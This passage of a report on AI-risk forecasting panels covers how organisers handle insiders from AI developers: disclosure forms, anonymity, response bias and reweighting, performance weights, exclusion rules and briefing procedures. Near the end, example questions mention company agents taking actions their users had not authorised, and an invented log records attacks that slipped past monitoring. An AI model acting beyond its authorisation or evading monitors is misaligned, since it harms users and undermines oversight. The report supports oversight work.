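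Making written reasons optional helps insiders who can lawfully give a number but not explain it. If the form requires an explanation, an insider may invent one from public facts, which could mislead the other panelists. But without reasons, nobody can check whether an unusual answer comes from knowledge or enthusiasm. All panelists should be allowed to skip the explanation, and the form shouldn't include a box marked "I can't explain this for confidentiality reasons", because ticking it beside an estimate of 97% would reveal that confidential information supports a high estimate.

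An organiser can also delay publication. In the cases with known dates, insiders' lead over the public lasted at most about six weeks, so those secrets would have been public before results delayed by two months appeared. That delay would also have made some of the forecasts useless, since the record in LEAP's time-horizon question was out of date within 18 days. As a compromise, the organiser can publish the median promptly and hold back individual answers. A delay doesn't undo a breach of contract, though, because the insider has already told the organiser.

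These precautions don't cover the software the organiser uses. Field and colleagues recorded their interviews on Google Meet, transcribed them with a private copy of OpenAI's Whisper or with Otter.AI, and used Anthropic's Claude for some of the analysis of the anonymised transcripts. Their participants included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some presumably discussed their employer using a rival's product. There is no sign that any company looked at the recordings, but a nervous insider might still have worried about it. Organisers can record and transcribe interviews on a computer they control without much difficulty.

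Finally, organisers should record who refuses, and why. Field and colleagues don't say how many of the 157 researchers they invited but didn't interview were insiders. An optional question would help, with answers such as "my employer's rules don't allow it", "I'm worried about the consequences" and "I don't have time". If most insiders choose the first answer, some of them may be able to take part if the organiser chooses better questions. If most choose the second, the organiser needs to improve anonymity and build trust. Some people won't reply at all, probably including those who are most afraid.

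### What panelists should disclose, and to whom

The organiser needs to know more about each panelist than anyone else does. A disclosure form should ask about all paid work, including consulting, and about any shares kept from past jobs. Equity may be more informative as a percentage of the panelist's total wealth than as a dollar figure, since a million dollars of stock could be nearly all of one employee's wealth and a small part of another's.

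Household ties matter too, and are easy to forget. A panelist whose partner works at a frontier developer might have no personal stake in the company but share finances with someone who does. The disclosure can be short. *When AI starts writing itself*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, discloses in one sentence that its author's partner works at Google DeepMind.

One person on the organiser's staff can keep the names and completed forms, and give analysts only code numbers and broad categories. The other audiences need less:

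| What the form asks | What fellow panelists see | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Employers, including part-time work and consulting | Whether a comment comes from someone at a frontier developer | Number of panelists in each broad group |
| Role and seniority | Nothing | Numbers of technical, policy and executive staff, with all developers combined |
| Equity as a share of wealth | Nothing | Number with none, with less than a quarter and with more |
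| Jobs at developers in the past five years, and shares kept | Nothing | Number of former employees, and how many still own shares |
| Grants, free model access or promised donations from a developer | Nothing | Number with any of these |
| Employer of a partner or close relative | Nothing | Number with a household tie to a developer |

It is difficult to decide whether to tell fellow panelists that someone works for a developer. Disclosure helps keep them from mistaking a developer's talking points for an outsider's independent view, but it may lead some to defer to the insider and others to dismiss a good argument. The best compromise is probably to show the affiliation on written comments but not on numerical answers, because panelists can check an argument on its merits, whereas an estimate of 97% labelled as an insider's is mostly a clue about what the company is planning.

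### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure can backfire. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar. Each guesser saw the jar briefly from a distance and received advice from someone who had examined it closely. Guessers and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Other advisers earned more when it was high, and the researchers told only some guessers about this conflict of interest.

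Advisers who were paid for high guesses gave higher advice, and went higher still when they knew the guesser had been told about this conflict of interest. Guessers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were worse than those of guessers who didn't know about it.

The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount their advice. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate once the guesser had been warned. The second explanation is more worrying for panels, because an insider who has just declared $10 million in shares could likewise feel that the organiser has been warned.

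Results from later experiments are more mixed. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that people can feel pressed to follow advice from someone who has disclosed a conflict of interest, because rejecting it looks like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. Sah reported in 2019 that disclosure can also make advisers less biased if it reminds them of a professional duty to put clients first.

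Disclosure may have little effect even on expert readers. In a randomised trial at a medical journal (Leslie John and colleagues, 2019), peer reviewers who received authors' conflict-of-interest statements rated papers much the same as reviewers who didn't.

A panelist has a much weaker motive than an adviser who is paid for every high guess, so the coin-jar result may exaggerate the danger for panels. An organiser can still take some easy precautions, such as collecting the forms at enrolment, long before the first forecast, and attaching any label itself instead of having insiders announce their conflicts. If insiders' ties might change the result, the organiser should show readers how much it changes instead of expecting them to correct for it in their heads.

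### How employer, role and seniority identify a person

The more an organiser discloses about insiders, the easier it is to work out who they are. An invented developer with 5,000 employees shows how quickly a few harmless facts narrow the search:

| What a reader knows about the panelist | Employees who fit |
|---|---|
| Works at the developer | 5,000 |
| Works there on safety research | 150 |
| Leads a safety research team there | 10 |
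| Leads a safety research team there and joined in the past year | 2 |

A colleague could probably guess from the panelist's writing style which of the two it was. The employer is likely to be best at this, because it knows everyone's role and start date. It is also the reader a frightened panelist worries about most.

Researchers' openness about recruitment can make participants easier to identify. Field and colleagues published the search terms and the names of several conference workshops they used to find participants, as good scientific practice requires. A determined reader could use these to list likely invitees. The researchers protected the seven insiders well by describing each as a research scientist at a "Frontier AI Company", a category covering five developers.

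They were less careful with some academics. They told participants in the consent script that quotations would be labeled only by occupational group. But in an appendix, one PhD student's label includes a university and one professor's includes a country. Participants could review their quotations, so these two may have agreed to the extra detail. If they didn't, the detail made them easier to identify for no obvious benefit to the reader.

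Broad categories and a minimum group size prevent most of these problems. The US agency that runs Medicare generally doesn't publish counts of one to ten patients. Under the same rule, LEAP could report on its 20 people from five leading companies as one group, but it couldn't report on most of the companies separately, since they average four people each. The MIT study's nine panelists from frontier companies would be too few to report on even as one group. A minimum of five would be more practical for panels this small, and it would still rule out reporting on most combinations of employer and role.

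A minimum size isn't always enough. If all six insiders in a group answer between 95% and 99%, the group's result reveals what each of them thinks. Groups also change between surveys. Suppose six insiders have a mean of 50% in one month. One then leaves, and the other five give the same answers as before, with a mean of 44%. Anyone who knows who left can work out that person's answer:

6 × 50 − 5 × 44 = 80.

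This is a particular risk for a monthly panel such as LEAP, which may lose insiders when they change jobs. Rounding reported medians to the nearest five points would make the calculation much harder, and readers would lose little information.

### How insiders declared their interests in a September 2026 paper

People who sign a paper have given up anonymity, so they can declare their interests in full. Chan and colleagues' paper on automated AI research, published on 28 September 2026, has 22 authors. The paper lists Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI, Jack Clark at Anthropic, Anton Korinek at both Anthropic and the University of Virginia, and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. It has no section on competing interests, and its acknowledgements thank people for feedback, figures and a translation but don't mention funding or shares.

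The affiliations are also incomplete. The paper lists Dawn Song only as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. According to TechRadar's *Pour la nouvelle patronne de la recherche en IA chez Meta*, she had already announced that she was joining Meta's AI division. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that she is Meta's vice president of AI research. Song may have done her share of the work before she started at Meta, but a reader who relied on the paper would count four authors with company posts when there were five.

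Stan reports that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). Writing in a personal capacity means the authors' employers haven't endorsed the text, but it doesn't release anyone from a confidentiality agreement. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, also has the same stake in the company whichever capacity he writes in.

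The paper also relies on evidence from its authors' employers. Two of its most striking figures come from Anthropic, which reports that AI writes over 80% of its code and that the share of research work AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Chan and colleagues credit both figures to Anthropic, but readers have to compare the reference list with the author list to discover that Clark co-wrote the report containing the first. His involvement doesn't make that figure wrong, and no outsider could have produced it. Chan and colleagues call companies' voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven, and want governments to consider requiring standard reports.

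It isn't clear which way these interests would bias the paper. Its proposals include mandatory reporting and independent auditors inside AI companies, which would burden several authors' employers, but investors may be pleased to read that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years. Because all 22 authors signed one text, readers can't tell whether the insiders made it more or less alarming. A panel that records each person's answer separately can at least compare insiders' answers with everyone else's.

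Readers who see only GovAI's web summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, learn even less about the authors. The summary, from the lead author's research institute, names about half of them and gives no affiliations. The paper could have dealt with its largest omissions in two more sentences, one saying that Clark co-founded Anthropic, owns shares in it and helped write a report that the paper relies on, and one saying that Song has a post at Meta.

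## Counting insiders in the result and reporting their answers separately

An organiser needs to know which insiders answered before deciding how much their answers should count. Staff of AI companies turn down invitations to expert panels more often than other experts do, and the few who accept may not think like their colleagues.

### Who answers the invitation

In LEAP, staff of the ten "top AI labs" made up 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. On those figures, someone at a top lab was only about 40% as likely to take part as anyone else on the list. The wider industry group also answered less often than the other groups, both in LEAP and in the survey of economic forecasts by Karger and colleagues:

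| Study and group | Invitations | People who took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| LEAP, computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| LEAP, economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| LEAP, policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Karger and colleagues, industry | 2,209 | 30 | 1.4% |
| Karger and colleagues, policy | 594 | 27 | 4.5% |

In the LEAP rows, people are grouped by how the organisers found them, so the industry count is 57 here but 76 after people reported their current jobs. Karger and colleagues' invitations include some duplicates. Both studies took many industry contacts from a commercial database, so some emails probably went to people who had changed jobs. In both studies, though, policy experts were about three times as likely as industry staff to take part, and bad addresses are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

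A low response rate does no harm if the people who answer are a random selection. If they aren't, it makes even a slight tendency matter a lot. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error in 2018:

error in the average = *ρ* × *σ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*)

Here *f* is the share of people who answer, *σ* is the standard deviation of everyone's views, and *ρ* is the correlation between a person's view and whether they answer. If the correlation is 0.05, which is too small for anyone to notice, and half of those invited answer, the average is off by 0.05 standard deviations. It is off by 0.23 at the 4.5% response rate of Karger and colleagues' policy experts, and by 0.43 at their industry rate of 1.4%.

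There are good reasons to expect some correlation. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour for a survey that took eight hours on average. That is decent pay for a PhD student but hardly matters to an engineer with $10 million in shares, so the engineers who took part probably had another reason, such as a strong interest in the subject. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of LEAP's invitees and 28% of its respondents, so they were about 2.4 times as likely as others to take part.

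Murphy and colleagues cite an older example, a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2014 as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Experts in theoretical AI were more likely than others to respond and also more likely to worry about AI's effects. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), by contrast, people who said they would probably join a survey panel that combines humans and AI had a clearly more positive attitude to AI than those who said they wouldn't. Neither result is about developers' staff. A worried insider may be unusually keen to answer a survey on AI risk, or unusually afraid of being caught doing so, and we don't know which is more common.

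Insiders who join a panel don't necessarily answer every question. Murphy and colleagues mention that several LEAP panelists waive questions because they have inside information. An organiser should therefore report how many insiders answered each question, since the number on the panel can be higher.

### What reweighting can correct

Pollsters adjust for uneven response by reweighting, giving some people's answers more weight so that the respondents match the invited population on chosen traits. The organiser records a trait for everyone invited, such as whether they work at a top lab. Each respondent's weight is then their group's share of the invitees divided by its share of the respondents.

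LEAP's weights raised top-lab staff's share of respondents from 8% to 16%, slightly short of the 18% target. If the weights depended on that trait alone, each top-lab respondent would get a weight of 16/8 = 2.0, and everyone else would get 84/92 ≈ 0.91.

Unequal weights make an average noisier, as if fewer people had answered. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which as a share of the real one is

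1 ÷ (0.08 × 2.0² + 0.92 × 0.91²) ≈ 0.92.

LEAP's 339 experts would then be equivalent to about 312 equally weighted ones, which is a small loss. Weighting on more traits reduces the effective sample further. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of people who use AI assistants, weighting by age and education reduced the effective sample from roughly 2,030 to about 1,800, and adding the industry people worked in reduced it to about 1,320.

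Murphy and colleagues weighted on eight traits using raking. In this method, the organiser adjusts the weights to fit the first trait, then the second, which slightly spoils the fit on the first, and repeats the cycle through all the traits until the shares settle. The adjustments for different traits roughly multiply. Ignoring the other six traits, an insider with ties to effective altruism, a group whose share the weights cut from 28% to 12%, would get a weight of about 0.9, while a colleague without such ties would get about 2.4. Raking also fits each trait separately, so the weighted shares of insiders and effective altruists can both be correct even if too many of the insiders are effective altruists.

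The target share is also a choice. For LEAP's first round of invitations, the organisers aimed for ten people from each of the top five developers on two rankings of language models, and six from each of the next ten, regardless of how many people the companies employed. If they had aimed for twenty from each of the top five, the target share would have been higher and each insider would have counted for more. In the survey of AI assistants, the choice of population to match changed the results far more than the details of the weighting did.

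A more serious limitation is that reweighting corrects the number of insiders but can't make the ones who answered typical of those who didn't. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gives the assumption behind the method as a formula:

*Y* ⊥ *S* | *X*

*Y* is a person's answer, *S* is whether they responded, and *X* is the set of traits the researchers recorded. The formula means that among people with the same recorded traits, those who respond and those who don't hold the same views. In that survey, the recorded traits were a scientist's field, publications, citations, career length and earlier use of AI. LEAP records employment at a top lab but can't weight on how worried an employee is, because nobody knows that about those who didn't respond.

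If the assumption fails badly enough, reweighting can make a result worse. For example, an organiser might invite 100 insiders, of whom 40 think the risk of some catastrophe is 20% and 60 think it is 2%. The average across all 100 is 9.2%. If eight of the 40 and three of the 60 respond, the average among respondents is 15.1%. The average among outsiders on the panel is 5%.

If insiders make up 8% of the panel, its average is 5.8%. Reweighting them to 16% raises the average to 6.6%, but with typical insiders at 16% it would have been 5.7%. The organiser has moved the result further from the right answer by giving more weight to an unusual group.

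Large weights are risky for the same reason. The researchers who surveyed scientists treated nobody as having less than a 2% chance of responding, which keeps any one person's weight from becoming enormous. Karger and colleagues' industry staff, at 1.4%, would fall below that minimum. Karger and colleagues reweighted only their economists because they considered the other groups too small. They advise readers to treat those groups' results as describing the participants and not the populations they came from, which is sensible with 27 industry professionals.

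Reweighting barely changed LEAP's results. The largest shift in any forecast across the first three surveys was 0.38 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the eight recorded traits have little effect on the headline results, but Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that those traits may not capture all the differences in opinion.

### How much three insiders can change a median

Insiders can matter much more on a small panel. Consider an invented panel of twelve people who estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The nine outsiders answer 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10 and 20%, and the three insiders answer 10, 15 and 30%. The result depends on how the organiser counts the insiders:

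| Weight of each insider | Median | Lowest and highest median that any three insider answers could produce |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% to 5% |
| Same as an outsider | 6.5% | 2.5% to 6.5% |
| Twice an outsider | 10% | 1% to 10% |

The same twelve people can therefore produce a median of 5% or 10%, depending on how insiders are counted. All three ways of counting are defensible. An organiser might leave insiders out because they have a stake in the result, count them equally because there is no proof of bias, or count them double because they were half as likely to accept the invitation. If a government will act only on a median above 5%, whether it acts will depend on the method chosen.

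An organiser should publish the result both with and without insiders. If the two figures are close, the insiders' own answers had little effect on the result. If they are far apart, readers need to know that before using either one. The organiser should choose the headline figure before seeing any answers, to avoid being tempted to pick the more striking one.

The last column of the table is useful when there are too few insiders to report on. An organiser can calculate it from just the outsiders' answers and the number of insiders, so publishing it reveals nothing about what any insider thinks. In this example, it would show readers that three equally weighted insiders could not have pushed the median above 6.5%, even if all of them had answered 100%. Those same answers would raise the panel's mean much further, from 6.1% without insiders to about 30%.

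Results without insiders would also help support Murphy and colleagues' claim that LEAP's panel offers an expert view "free from the potential distorting effects of financial incentives" that may influence industry leaders' public statements. LEAP's answers are more private than a chief executive's interview, but industry employees have a quarter of the weight in its expert results, and some of them presumably own shares in developers. Medians calculated without top-lab staff would show how much the results depend on people with those incentives.

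### The case for one figure and the case for two

A single pooled figure is easier to understand and quote than separate ones. An organiser who pools the answers also avoids presuming that insiders are biased, which nobody has shown for forecasts of AI risk. If the organiser singles out developers' employees, readers may assume that everyone else is neutral, although the outsiders may include a professor who consults for a developer and a policy researcher who depends on grants from one.

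It is also hard to decide how many such breakdowns to report. Someone who wants LEAP's results without top-lab staff may next want them without effective altruists or without Americans. Five such groups, each either included or left out, would give 32 possible medians, and people could quote whichever suited them. An organiser should limit the extra figures to one or two groups chosen in advance. Current employees of developers are a reasonable choice because they have both a direct stake and access that other panelists lack.

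The main argument for reporting insiders' answers separately is that readers can then decide how much to trust them. Müller and Bostrom took a similar approach to differences of belief. They invited four groups, including participants at a philosophy conference, who were often sceptical of claims about easy progress in AI, and at a conference devoted to building artificial general intelligence. Readers who know which group gave an answer can allow for that group's enthusiasm or scepticism. A pooled figure would depend on how many people from each group the organisers happened to recruit.

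Reporting insiders' answers separately requires enough insiders, though. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts about AI systems that might have conscious experiences, had 67 participants, two of whom worked in industry. The median of two answers is their average, and publishing it could reveal a lot about both people.

Three insiders are not much better. In the invented panel their median is 15%, but it would have been 22.5% if the one who answered 10% had not taken part. If the three were chosen at random from their colleagues, each one's answer is equally likely to be above or below the median of the whole group. All three then have a one in four chance of being on the same side of it, so even the full range of their answers, from 10% to 30%, has only a 75% chance of including the group's median.

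With six insiders, the chance that the range of their answers includes the group's median rises to 97%. Six is therefore a reasonable minimum on statistical grounds alone, and it is close to the minimum of five that would help protect panelists' anonymity. With 20 insiders, the number of LEAP panelists at five leading companies, the range of the middle ten answers would include the median about 96% of the time. These percentages hold only if the insiders who answered are typical of those who didn't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

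Labels can also lead readers to dismiss a good answer. If the insiders' median is 2%, some critics will say they are protecting their shares, and if it is 30%, others will say they are advertising how powerful their products are. Journalists may instead quote only the insiders, since "AI company staff see a 15% chance of disaster" makes a better headline than a pooled median.

Insiders may also answer differently if they know that their group's median will be reported separately. In the example, three equally weighted insiders could move the pooled median only between 2.5% and 6.5%, but they alone determine the insiders' median. Someone who would answer honestly as one of twelve panelists may feel like a spokesperson when only three answers are grouped together. This is a reason to give the most prominence to the panel's figures with and without insiders, and to put the insiders' own median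 in an appendix if the group is large enough to report one.

### Weighting by performance instead of employer

An organiser who gives insiders extra weight on the assumption that they know more is using employment at an AI developer as a proxy for skill. It would be better to measure skill directly. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*.

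Panelists first answer test questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the panelists don't. For each quantity, a panelist estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If these estimates are well calibrated, the true value should fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles about nine times in ten.

The organiser then calculates two scores. The first measures calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. It is the probability that a panelist would have a record at least this poor if their percentiles were right. Someone whose 90% ranges miss the truth on five out of ten questions would get almost no weight, because if those ranges were right, a record that poor would occur only about once in 600 times. The score helps show whether an insider's narrow ranges are justified.

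The second score is for information, and rewards narrow ranges. The three percentiles divide the plausible range into four bands, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If *p* is a band's probability and *r* is its share of the plausible range, the score is the sum over the four bands of

*p* × ln(*p*/*r*).

A panelist's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if their calibration is too poor.

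*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) re-examines whether such weights improve forecasts. Supporters of the method say they usually do. Critics have replied that the advantage shrinks when different questions are used to set the weights and to test the result.

Organisers who use the classical model normally publish the experts' names and affiliations but not who gave which answer, according to the encyclopedia entry copied on Knowledge (XXG). They keep a record of who said what for reviewers to check. Readers can therefore see that insiders took part but can't calculate the result without them, so the organiser has to do that calculation.

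For panels on AI risk, the main flaw is that test questions about AI companies reward inside information. A panelist who knows almost nothing can be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, but insiders gain through the information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. On test questions where any answer from 0 to 100 is plausible, an outsider's 90% range might cover the middle 50 points and an insider's the middle 17, roughly the difference in precision in the earlier benchmark example. If both give a median of 50, the outsider's information score is about 0.37 and the insider's is about 1.3. With equal calibration, the insider gets about three and a half times as much weight.

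Those weights would be fair for forecasting next year's benchmark scores, but the organiser would also apply them to a question about extinction, where inside information adds very little. In the panel of twelve, the three insiders would have 54% of the total weight, and the median would again be 10%.

This could happen with one of LEAP's questions. In the survey that closed in December 2025, panelists forecast the average value per employee of the top AI companies, which was then $14.2 million. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance that the 2026 figure would be $13 million or less and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. An executive who knew the price of an upcoming share sale and the hiring plan could have given a much narrower range, but that knowledge would not qualify them to estimate the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity.

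Performance weights can also put honest insiders at a disadvantage. An insider who declines to answer questions on which they have secret information gives up the easiest points, while a less scrupulous colleague who answers them gets more weight on all the other questions.

An organiser can keep insiders from gaining an advantage in scoring by using only questions on which no panelist has inside information, such as what a legislature will pass or how many people will report using chatbots at work. But the further the questions are from AI development, the less they show about a panelist's understanding of it. An organiser can also use the calibration score alone, which filters out overconfident panelists without rewarding inside information.

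Reliable accuracy scores take a long time to collect. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that organisers may lack the resources to ask the 100 or more soon-to-resolve questions that such scores can require. LEAP asks five or six questions a month, so it would need 17 to 20 months to ask 100, even if all of them resolved quickly. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* offers a partial solution for new panels. Psychometric traits are useful predictors of a forecaster's accuracy when there is little past performance to judge, though past performance becomes the better predictor as the record grows. Knowing an employer's launch schedule also wouldn't improve an insider's score on a psychometric test.

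Performance weights may not change the result much. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy records from 24 earlier short-term questions for 832 of LEAP's members of the public. They compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half on 68 forecasts about AI. The two halves were statistically indistinguishable on 50% of the forecasts, and the more accurate half expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. Results for experts could differ, but until experts have accuracy records, equal weights are the easiest to defend. An organiser who tries performance weights should publish the equally weighted median beside the weighted one and report insiders' share of the total weight.

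## Leaving insiders out, or consulting them without counting their answers

If organisers leave insiders out, they don't have to decide how much insiders' answers should count. Some official bodies on AI exclude insiders, and for some panels this is the right choice. But banning employees loses information, and people with equally strong ties to a developer can still take part. Organisers can recover some of that information by asking insiders for facts and arguments and leaving the estimates to others.

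### When exclusion makes sense

Insiders have the most to gain or lose from a panel that helps regulate their employers. The EU's scientific panel on AI, which was set up to support enforcement of the AI Act, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of members to support an alert, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. If an OpenAI employee had a seat, they could vote on an alert about an OpenAI model.

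A milder rule would let insiders join but require them to abstain from votes about their employer. However, an alert about Google's or Anthropic's model could help OpenAI, so an OpenAI employee would have a conflict of interest in those votes too. They would have to abstain from nearly every vote on a frontier model, and there would be little point in having them on the panel.

Trade secrets are another argument for excluding insiders. A panel member in charge of a task can request information from a developer if a third of the panel agrees. If the AI Office accepts the request, the Commission asks the developer for the information and shares it only with the members working on that task. No developer would want a rival's engineer among those members, so excluding insiders may give this panel more inside information than including them would.

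Public trust matters too. When the UN General Assembly appointed its own scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the UK listed trust in the panel's independence among the "essential ingredients" of its legitimacy, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. An organiser may be able to show that a median is the same with and without insiders, but most people who hear the headline figure will never see that comparison, and they may well hear that some panelists work for AI companies.

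Finally, nobody knows how to correct for insiders' bias, since its size and even its direction are unknown. Excluding insiders avoids this problem but doesn't make the remaining panel unbiased. For example, there would be less to offset the pressure on academics to sound sceptical about rapid progress.

### What a ban on employees loses and misses

In the earlier benchmark example, seeing an internal result raised the estimated chance of a score above 70 from about 20% to about 58%. Replacing the insider with ten more outsiders would leave the panel near 20%, because they would all have the same public evidence. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommends keeping industry off the UN panel's main committee but calls industry professionals' information on AI's capabilities and risks "unparalleled".

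A panel without insiders also lags behind private developments. In the cases with known dates, the lag was at most about six weeks, but it is longer for a panel that relies on published research, because someone has to do the research first. The UN panel summarises existing research in an annual report. If a study appears just after one report is finished, the panel might not cover it for a year, unless it does so in a separate brief.

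Bans on employees can also exclude people with little financial stake in frontier AI while allowing others with a large one. During their two-year term, members of the EU panel can't be employees of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. On a plain reading, this rule would exclude an applicant who works for a ten-person company that sells AI scheduling software to dentists, but not one who left a frontier developer last month and still has $5 million in vested shares.

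The first applicant might still be turned down. Members must be impartial and publicly declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family. But the Commission would have to judge whether the shares matter, which is the kind of judgement a simple ban is supposed to avoid.

An earlier draft of the regulation required members to have no conflict of interest. The Commission narrowed this to independence from providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The narrower rule is easier to apply, and the original might have excluded most of the people worth appointing. An academic who has campaigned for years to stop advanced AI also has a stake in the answer, as does one whose reputation depends on a theory that current methods will soon stall, or a researcher whose institute relies on a donor with shares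 in a developer.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* is more flexible. It advises against eliciting judgements from employees of the companies the commission licenses "unless their knowledge is unique in the technical community". Applied to AI, this exception would let insiders answer questions about an unreleased model's test scores but not about extinction by 2100.

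### How existing AI panels handle independence

The EU's rule is the strictest of the official ones. Article 68 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of providers. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. The panel can still consult companies. If at least three members ask, its chair can have the secretariat organise hearings with stakeholders, and the Commission publishes who took part and what the hearings concluded.

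The UN panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) excludes UN employees but not employees of AI companies. Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. At most two members can share an affiliation, so staff of five frontier developers could in theory fill ten of the 40 seats.

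In an article for the UN Information Center in Washington, Minkara lists the private sector among the panel members' backgrounds. Concerns extend beyond companies, though. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine objected that an expert Russia had nominated might have a conflict of interest.

The UK government asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI. His advisory panel has nominees from about 30 countries and representatives of the EU, OECD and UN, so developers have no seats of their own. Under its procedures, the report must explain where experts disagree and may record dissenting views, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

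Frontier Watch is a much smaller, private project that plans to publish a quarterly assessment of AI capability. Q16 PBC, the company behind it, argues that such an assessment shouldn't rely on the chief executives of frontier developers because they have "a clear conflict of interest". It asks that panelists not work for any developer it assesses. This rule covers all employees, though a junior engineer has far less reason than a chief executive to promote the company. It also keeps insiders from answering questions about current capability, the subject they know most about.

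| Body | Can insiders be members? | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | No | Alerts, opinions and recommendations |
| UN scientific panel | Yes, with disclosure and at most two members per affiliation | Written assessments |
| International AI Safety Report | Countries and international organisations choose the advisers | Written assessments |
| Frontier Watch | No, if they work for a developer it assesses | Combined judgements of AI capability |
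| LEAP | Yes | Probabilities and other forecasts |
| MIT Delphi study | Yes | Probabilities |

None of the three official bodies is tasked with eliciting probabilities. Frontier Watch describes its method as structured elicitation but doesn't specify in its announcement whether panelists will give probabilities. The two large panels that do elicit probabilities, LEAP and the MIT study, both admit insiders.

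This difference makes some sense. One persistent member of a group that writes a report together can get a sentence changed, and everyone else then signs it, whereas one member's answer can barely move the median of a large panel. The organiser of a research panel therefore has less reason than the Commission to exclude insiders, unless a regulator plans to act on the panel's figure.

Morse and colleagues propose a compromise in which a core committee of 15 to 20 experts would have no direct ties to industry or government but would hear regularly from a separate council of company representatives. Specialist working groups of 15 to 20 people could each include up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society. The UN didn't adopt this structure, though its panel may consult outside experts informally.

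### The resource expert in earthquake studies

Seismologists have a more detailed version of this compromise. In the 1980s, two major studies of earthquake hazards at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States relied on expert judgement and got significantly different results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other sponsors then had the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) work out how such studies should use experts. The current version of the committee's method is in the Commission's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*.

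The guidelines separate the people who supply information from those who decide what it implies. A resource expert presents a data set at a workshop, explains how it was obtained and what its limitations are, and answers questions. For example, a geologist who has dug trenches across a fault might present the dates of past earthquakes and the uncertainty in each, but would not recommend a probability for the next one.

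A proponent expert argues for a particular model and defends it against criticism. A separate team decides how much weight each model gets, and neither kind of expert takes part in that decision. A panel of peer reviewers watches the process from the start. The reviewers also check the list of invited experts and can suggest others, which makes it harder for the team to hear from only one side.

An insider who reports how often a company's agents took unauthorised actions last month is acting as a resource expert, while one who argues that the company's safeguards would stop a dangerous model is acting as a proponent. Panelists need to know which role the insider is playing because, under the guidelines, a resource expert is supposed to be impartial, and an insider with shares in the company may find that difficult.

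The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's two documents differ on whether one person can switch between roles. The 2018 guidelines report that switching has been useful, since some experts who argued for their own models were willing to point out their weaknesses. The 2024 guidance warns that people find it hard to switch completely. For a panel on AI risk, it would be safer to have one insider present the facts and another make the argument. (The 2024 guidance also uses "proponent expert" differently, for the people who make the final judgements.)

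### Consulting insiders step by step

A panel on AI risk could adapt the method as follows:

1. Panelists write down the facts they need before they meet any insiders. "How safe is your model?" invites a sales pitch. "In how many of last month's internal runs did an agent take an action its user had not authorised, and how many runs did you check?" is much better.

2. The organiser sends the questions to insiders at several developers, early enough for them to find out what they are allowed to share. In one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's pilot studies, important design information about a power plant arrived only about a week before the experts' interviews. The plant's internal approval alone could take two weeks or longer.

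3. Panelists privately record their first estimates.

4. Insiders present their answers and take questions. They explain how the company collected the data and what it leaves out.

5. The insiders leave before panelists discuss probabilities. They don't see anyone's estimates, and they can later correct factual errors in the draft report but not comment on its conclusions.

6. The organiser logs each claim, and someone who is not on the panel checks as many as possible.

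7. Panelists read the log and estimate again. The organiser publishes the medians from before and after the briefing, so that readers can see how much the insiders changed the result.

An invented log might look like this:

| Claim | How to check it | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| "Our monitoring caught 95 of 100 simulated attacks." | Compare it with an outside evaluator's report on the same system | Confirmed, but the evaluator found other attacks that worked |
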